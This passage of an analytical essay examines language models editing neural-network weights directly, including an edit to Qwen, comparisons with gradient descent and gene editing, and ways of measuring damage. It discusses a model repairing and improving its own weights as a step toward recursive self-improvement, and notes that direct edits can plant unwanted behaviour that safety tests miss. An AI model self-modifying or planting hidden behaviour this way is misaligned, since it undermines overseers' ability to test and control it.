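2 × 100 billion × 50,000 = 10¹⁶ operations

Training takes about six operations per weight per token. With the same compute, an engineer could train Qwen3.5-0.8B on about 2 million tokens, but a network with 100 billion weights on only about 17,000, fewer than in one of Qwen's looping answers. The editor therefore has less training to beat on a larger network. This helps only if editing a large network takes no more reasoning than editing a small one. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to test the edits, which grows with the network.

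The protein comparison also suggests a different kind of editor, one that learns from many examples of weight edits, as protein-structure predictors learned from many known structures. These examples are easy to produce by changing some weights, running the network and recording what happens. In *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, Cohen and Shapira (2026) trained a fairly small network to read a description of a task and output a weight change for Qwen3.5-2B. Each change takes a few seconds on one small graphics processor.

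These changes raised the score on 59 of 75 public benchmarks and lowered it on 8. When Cohen and Shapira gave their network the same 16 labelled examples as LoRA, it did better than LoRA on 24 benchmarks and worse on 14. If the two methods were equally good and the benchmarks independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 14% of the time, so it is reasonable to call the result a tie. Even a tie is impressive for such a fast method, if we set aside the training the network needs first.

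Sutton wrote that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". Cohen and Shapira used gradient descent to train their network to edit weights, so it fits this advice more closely than Astra does. The Bitter Lesson could therefore favour editing weights without favouring weight-space programming, which requires an editor that reasons about what the weights do.

### Whose knowledge counts

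No one at MIT told Astra how to predict where a ball will land. Whether its networks still count as built on human knowledge depends on an ambiguity in Sutton's essay, which *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) calls a loophole. The essay is about knowledge that researchers put into their systems and doesn't mention knowledge that enters through the training data. For language models, nearly all of that knowledge comes from people.

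Rogers, who studies language processing, distinguishes a hard reading of the lesson ("scale is all you need") from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She argues that language models, often cited as proof of the soft reading, may show the opposite, because scaling them up has made the field more dependent on human work. For example, developers select training data to do well on particular benchmarks. In her view, this replaces writing hundreds of patterns by hand with sampling hundreds of examples of each pattern. Synthetic text does not remove the dependence, since it can teach a model the form of a summary but cannot supply new facts.

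Weight-space programming uses the loophole twice. Astra learned about liberties and eyes from human writing, then put these ideas into a network that had seen no human games. Read literally, Sutton's essay would count the researchers as having built nothing in. But the finished network contains what people have discovered, which he advised against. Toumbourou writes that language models "were trained on human knowledge", although he adds that they now have a lot to teach people.

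Where an idea came from matters less than whether the editor can improve on it. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while AlphaZero learned only from self-play and became stronger. Rogers objects to comparing language with games because a game can generate endless data of uniform quality, whereas someone has to write every text. Weight editing is like a game in this respect, because a computer can measure the results of as many edits as it has time for. A language model could therefore get better at editing through practice, without further human examples. Her objection still applies to what an edited network has to know, since practice at editing will not supply facts about medicine, for example.

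The favourable argument depends on this practice leading to new concepts, but the concepts that language models have written into networks so far are mostly textbook ones. The opposing argument depends on this being a permanent limit, which none of the experiments ran long enough to show.

### Whether more computation makes better edits

An editor can use computation for testing, for reasoning or for its own earlier training. The best evidence that more computation helps is for testing. Qwen's scores and the Go network's win rates were highest with the largest budgets of forward passes, though most budgets were run only once. Toumbourou's digit experiment is more detailed because it records every attempt. In its best run, the error on the test images fell from 11% at attempt 31 to 8.7% at attempt 50.

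That is about the fall one would expect if the error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts:

√(31/50) ≈ 0.79 and 8.7/11 ≈ 0.79

If this rate continued, halving the error again would take 200 attempts, and halving it twice would take 800. Gradient descent would be far ahead by then. Two points from one run can't establish such a trend, but they don't suggest a plateau either.

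It is less clear that more reasoning helps. Barry's linear program did in minutes the part of the Qwen edit that took Astra hours. More capable models do seem to produce better edits. Toumbourou found that Claude Fable 5.2 did considerably better than Opus 5.5, and only the largest of the four models in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* improved itself. But models become more capable largely through more gradient descent.

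The Bitter Lesson also implies that knowledge written directly into weights should help less as training increases. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides figures for a first check. AI agents wrote small modules, called implants, directly as weights and attached them to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, whose own weights stayed fixed. The implants include a calculator, a mistake detector and a memory that lets the model retry a problem. Papailiopoulos then compared reinforcement learning with and without the implants.

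| | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41 | 13 |
| With implants | 55 | 35 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54 | 46 |
| After reinforcement learning with implants | 60 | 48 |

The implants add 14 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 22 on IFEval without reinforcement learning, but only 6 and 2 with it. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and matters less later. On GSM8K, however, the implants still add 12 points after reinforcement learning (80% versus 68%), perhaps because a calculator does exact arithmetic that a small network has trouble learning. These results come from one small model, and testing it with several amounts of training would make them more informative.

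### A curve that would decide

The two readings predict different curves. To test them, researchers would have to compare editing fairly with training, using many different amounts of compute, and plot each method's error on new problems against the number of operations, with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot, the error of trained language models has followed a nearly straight line over many orders of magnitude. If the lesson favours weight-space programming, the line for editing should also stay straight and fall at least as steeply as the line for training. If the lesson counts against it, the editor's error should start lower than training's, because the editor already has some information about the task, and then level off.

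A comparison of training and editing has to cover a wide range of amounts of computation. Suppose, using invented figures, that training has an error of 80% × C^(−1/4), where C is the amount of computation, and editing has an error of 10% + 20% × C^(−1/2). The 10% is the error left by whatever the editor cannot put into weights by reasoning about the task.

| Computation (C) | Error with editing (%) | Error with training (%) |
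|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 80.0 |
| 16 | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| 256 | 11.3 | 20.0 |
| 4,096 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| 65,536 | 10.1 | 5.0 |

Training overtakes editing just before 4,096, but an experiment that stopped at 256 would show editing well ahead. The MIT budgets of 10, 25 and 50 passes span only a factor of five.

The choice of task matters as much as the range. Breakout would overstate the editor's ability at any budget, while a test of medical facts would mostly measure what the editor had read. Handwritten digits are a better choice because no short rule can classify them and training takes little enough compute to measure at every budget. Toumbourou's experiment could provide the editor's curve if someone extended it from 50 attempts to several thousand and repeated it with larger networks, so that the limit of 5,994 weights didn't cause a plateau. Repeating it with successive generations of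 language models would show whether a better editor lowers the level at which the curve flattens or only reaches the same level sooner.

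## The comparison with gene editing

Some of the news coverage compared weight-space programming with gene editing, whereas researchers compared it with earlier ways of building AI. Franzen's VentureBeat article, published on 2 November 2026, the same day as the MIT post, had a headline that began "Like gene editing for neural networks". The phrase came from Yuchen Jin, who works at the software company Databricks and had no part in the research.

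Slashdot's *MIT Researchers Used GPT-6 Astra To Edit Qwen's Open Weights Directly* (2026) quotes a remark on X in which Jin called the result "cool as heck" and invited readers to imagine a large language model editing a smaller one's weights to "dramatically improve its capabilities". After the line about gene editing, Jin added, "Even cooler than distillation!" Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so Jin evidently saw weight editing as another way to make small models more capable. The Qwen edit only partly supports this, because it removed a fault without adding mathematical ability.

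### Genes, source code and machine code

Takehi instead compared weights to "readable, editable code", in which a model finds failures and patches them. But programmers write source code for other people to read and give its parts names, while training produces weights without names. Franzen also points out that single weights don't necessarily have the clear meanings that software functions have.

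In this respect trained weights are more like genes. Nobody wrote the human genome, and biologists often learn what a gene does by disabling it and seeing what goes wrong. Interpretability researchers do much the same with parts of networks. Takehi's comparison fits the networks that Astra wrote, because Astra designed a program first and each weight had a known purpose. Goedecke's comparison with compiled programs falls in between, because machine code comes from a designed program but no longer contains the names used in the source code.

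*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* also likens the 27B model's repair of its damaged copy to an injured animal's recovery. Scar tissue might be a closer parallel, since the repaired values were uncorrelated with the originals.

### What carries over

*Weekly reads 17/11/25* (2025), a bioinformatics newsletter, summarises a clinical trial of gene editing. Patients received one infusion of CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme with a guide molecule that leads it to a chosen stretch of DNA. The target was ANGPTL3, a gene whose protein raises blood fat levels. At the two highest doses, levels of this protein had fallen by about 75% after 60 days, and LDL cholesterol by about half.

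A small change therefore had a large effect, as it did in Qwen, where Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. But the location of the change matters much more in DNA. When Syed trained about as many of Qwen's weights by gradient descent, the choice of weights made little difference. Changing 130,000 randomly chosen letters of someone's DNA would be very unlikely to lower their cholesterol.

Gene editors and weight editors both have to find a target first. The ANGPTL3 treatment imitates a protective trait that some people are born with, so researchers already knew from those people what disabling the gene would do. Astra had no such example and had to find its target by experiment. Its target was also less specific than a gene, since other researchers stopped most of the loops by editing different layers.

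Copies inherit both gene edits and weight edits. When an edited liver cell divides, the new cells carry the edit, although the patient's children do not. Every copy of an edited weight file contains the edit, and a model fine-tuned from that file will probably keep at least part of it.

### What does not

Human genes have stable addresses. A given gene is in the same place on the same chromosome in nearly everyone, so one guide molecule can treat many patients. Weights have no such addresses. The hidden units of a layer can change places without affecting any output, as long as each unit's weights move with it. A layer of 32 units, like those in the MIT game networks, has

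32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

equivalent arrangements. Two training runs that start from different random numbers will almost certainly end in different ones, so column 700 of a matrix in one network has no particular relation to column 700 in the other. An edit made for one network therefore fits only that network and its close descendants.

A second difference is that many weights contribute to each behaviour, and each weight contributes to many behaviours. This differs from the popular idea of one gene for each trait, but less so from actual genetics. Thousands of genetic variants affect height, for example, and editing one would hardly change it. Skill at mathematics may resemble height, while Qwen's looping was more like a disorder with one strong cause. That would explain why Astra could fix the loops but could not improve Gemma.

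The comparison is weakest on reversibility. Astra's rule multiplied the loop component of each edited column by 1 − α, which is −5 at the strength it chose, α = 6. Someone who has only the edited file but knows the loop direction can apply the same rule again with α = 1.2. For a component that was originally 0.3, the two steps are:

0.3 × (1 − 6) = −1.5

−1.5 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.3

This restores the original model, apart from small rounding errors. At α = 1, however, the component would become zero, and nobody could recover its old value from the edited file alone. In practice the calculation is unnecessary because the original weights are still available as a backup, which a patient does not have. Maier notes that the MIT team also published the edit as an exact list of differences.

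Testing is faster too. Astra could try out an edit in minutes, and a bad result harmed nobody. In the trial, researchers had to increase the dose carefully and wait weeks for each patient's results. But these advantages apply only to copies the editor controls. If an edit turns out to be harmful after thousands of people have downloaded the model, the editor can publish a correction but can't make them install it.

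### Unintended effects

CRISPR-Cas9 sometimes cuts DNA at places that merely resemble its target. Biologists call these off-target cuts and look for them by sequencing the DNA of treated cells. The same check is easy for a network, because comparing the edited file with the original shows every changed weight. When Carlos Toledo made this comparison for Qwen, he found the changes in the parts of the network that the MIT post names, according to Radar Digital.

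Astra therefore changed the weights it intended to change. The main risk comes from what else those weights do, which is closer to pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, than to off-target cuts. In Syed's measurements, the Qwen edit shifted the residual stream about two-thirds as much on text that finished normally as on text that looped.

An editor can still change the wrong place if its diagnosis is wrong. For example, when the 27B model repaired its damaged copy, it also made needless changes to healthy matrices, which made the repair much less effective. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* reports that the whole repair changed only 0.013% of the weights in the matrices it touched, so changing a small percentage of weights does not guarantee a small effect.

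#### Why edits interfere

A rank-one edit uvᵀ, like ROME's or Astra's, adds (v · h)u to a layer's output, where h is the vector of hidden values. If v and h both have length 1, the edit adds all of u when h points along v. When h has a cosine of 0.1 with v, the edit adds a tenth of u, even if the input has nothing to do with the edit's purpose.

In a space with 3,584 dimensions, the number of hidden values in Qwen3.5-0.8B's MLPs, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 1/60. One edit therefore hardly affects unrelated inputs. If n edits are independent and equally strong, their unwanted pushes partly cancel, and the total grows as

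√n / 60

After 100 edits, the interference is about a sixth as large as one intended push, and after 3,600 it is as large as a whole one. Real hidden values usually overlap more than random ones, so the interference could build up much sooner. ROME reduces it by accounting for the hidden values that occur in ordinary text. An editor that tests each edit separately might find nothing wrong and still end up with a damaged model.

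#### How researchers measure the damage

The most direct method is to give both versions of a model the same questions and count the changes in each direction. In the 27B model's own three tests of its first successful edit to itself, 24 answers went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. An average score shows only the net gain of 13.

Some of the 11 losses may be due to chance rather than damage. Even with the same random seed, a slight change in the weights can alter one word early in an answer, which can then change the words that follow. Running the unedited model twice with different seeds would show how many answers change by chance.

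Researchers who add facts to a model usually measure whether it gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In Kim's test with 10,000 added facts, the model answered 97.4% of the reworded questions correctly. The measure for unrelated questions is easy to misread, because a wrong answer that stays the same counts as a success.

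Perplexity on ordinary text can reveal more general damage. In Kim's test, it changed by only 0.003% with Kim's method but rose above 1,000 with fine-tuning and LoRA. The model's perplexity on test documents had been 46.4. These figures show how badly repeated training updates can damage a model, but they don't measure the effects of direct weight edits, since Kim's method stores the facts outside the network. Perplexity can also miss the loss of a narrow skill that ordinary text rarely requires.

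#### What the MIT benchmarks could detect

Franzen and Maier both list MATH-500, GSM8K and IFEval as benchmarks for the edited Qwen, with Franzen citing the project's documentation. None of them is a test of factual knowledge, programming, images, languages other than English or the refusal of harmful requests.

All three scores rose, but they were poor tests for damage because the unedited model was already doing so badly. Its MATH-500 score could fall by at most 7.9 points. An edit that stopped the loops but weakened some of Qwen's abilities could still have raised every score. The 27B model's repair had the same problem, but worse. In its final test, 16 answers went from wrong to right, but none could go from right to wrong because the damaged copy had answered every question wrong.

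Side effects are easier to see where the original model does well, which for Qwen means when thinking is turned off. Coletti's and Syed's results in that mode suggest that any damage to mathematics, coding and instruction following is small. Tasks in which repetition is correct, such as copying a long list or writing a song with a chorus, are also worth testing, because an edit that discourages looping is most likely to interfere with them.

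Results on one task are weak evidence of how well a repair worked on others. The repaired copy of the 27B model scored 56% as high as the undamaged model on written mathematics. On ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether a model clicks the right part of a screen, it scored 96% as high (89 correct answers against 93).

### Cheaper repairs

Readers concluded, among other things, that gene editing for networks would make models cheaper to maintain. Chandan Singh of Voyage AI wrote that the MIT researchers were "actually *underselling* the approach", but neither Singh nor Jin mentions costs in the remarks Slashdot quotes. Franzen made that connection, suggesting that targeted edits could save time and computing power, but added that the researchers had not established any savings.

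*GPT-6徒手“修”好千问小模型，AI开始动别人的脑子了* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), goes further and argues that developers could come to fix small models by paying for some use of a larger one, without training equipment. It suggests that this could help teams with little computing power, which in its view include most Chinese companies that build AI applications, get around restrictions on it.

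The Qwen repair is a weak example of such savings, since users could avoid most of the loops simply by leaving thinking off. A repair requires finding the edit and checking that it does no harm. Thousands of users can share the work of finding a published edit to a popular model, so each user's share is small. Checking a direct edit takes about as much work as checking fine-tuning, because either can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. If the makers train a new version from scratch, someone has to find the edit again.

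### Faster progress

Maxime Fournes of Pause AI concluded that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress, Franzen reports. Pause AI wants to halt development of the most advanced AI until developers can prove it is safe and it is under democratic control.

Goedecke thinks language models will speed up AI research by improving training. That is a good answer to the claim about editing, but it would hardly reassure Fournes, who would presumably object just as much to faster progress through better training.

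The strongest evidence for Fournes's concern is that the 27B model improved itself by up to 6.6 points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* calls this ability "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. "Necessary" is too strong, since an AI system that designs better training methods could produce a more capable successor without editing any weights. The gains are also small, and the edits did not build on one another. But Fournes's warning is about what would happen if weight editing succeeded, and these early results can't rule out success.

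Better tools for reading weights could also help people check models for safety. 凤凰网 expects whoever is best at reading models to have an advantage in auditing them. Direct edits can plant unwanted behaviour in a model, so a safety test is reliable only for the exact weights tested.

### Whose model is it?

凤凰网 also asks who has the right to define and modify other people's models. Qwen is an open model from a Chinese company, while Astra, the model that diagnosed and changed it, is a closed model from an American company. Nobody can do the same to Astra without access to its weights. 凤凰网 worries that the owners of the strongest closed models could end up deciding what a correct model is.

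It then gives three reasons not to call this domination yet. The method has removed an obstacle but has not created new abilities. Companies that release open models knowingly give up some control so that more people will use the models, which are valuable partly because they can be repaired. Small open-source teams that can't afford to train models themselves may benefit most.

The MIT researchers edited a copy of Qwen, so Alibaba's own copy did not change, and anyone who prefers the original can still use it. Alibaba has released most of its open models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify them and share the result. Qwen's makers had themselves warned about the loops, so Astra was not imposing a foreign standard. Editing weights also does not require a closed American model. The 27B model that edited itself is an open Qwen model, and Barry's linear program did most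 of the editing on the smaller one without a language model.

Disputes are more likely over edits that change something the makers chose deliberately, such as which requests a model refuses. An open licence would normally allow those edits too. Users would then need to know that the edited model differs from the original, and Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes modified files to state prominently that they changed them. According to 凤凰网, regulators will have to look beyond individual models to the relationships between them.
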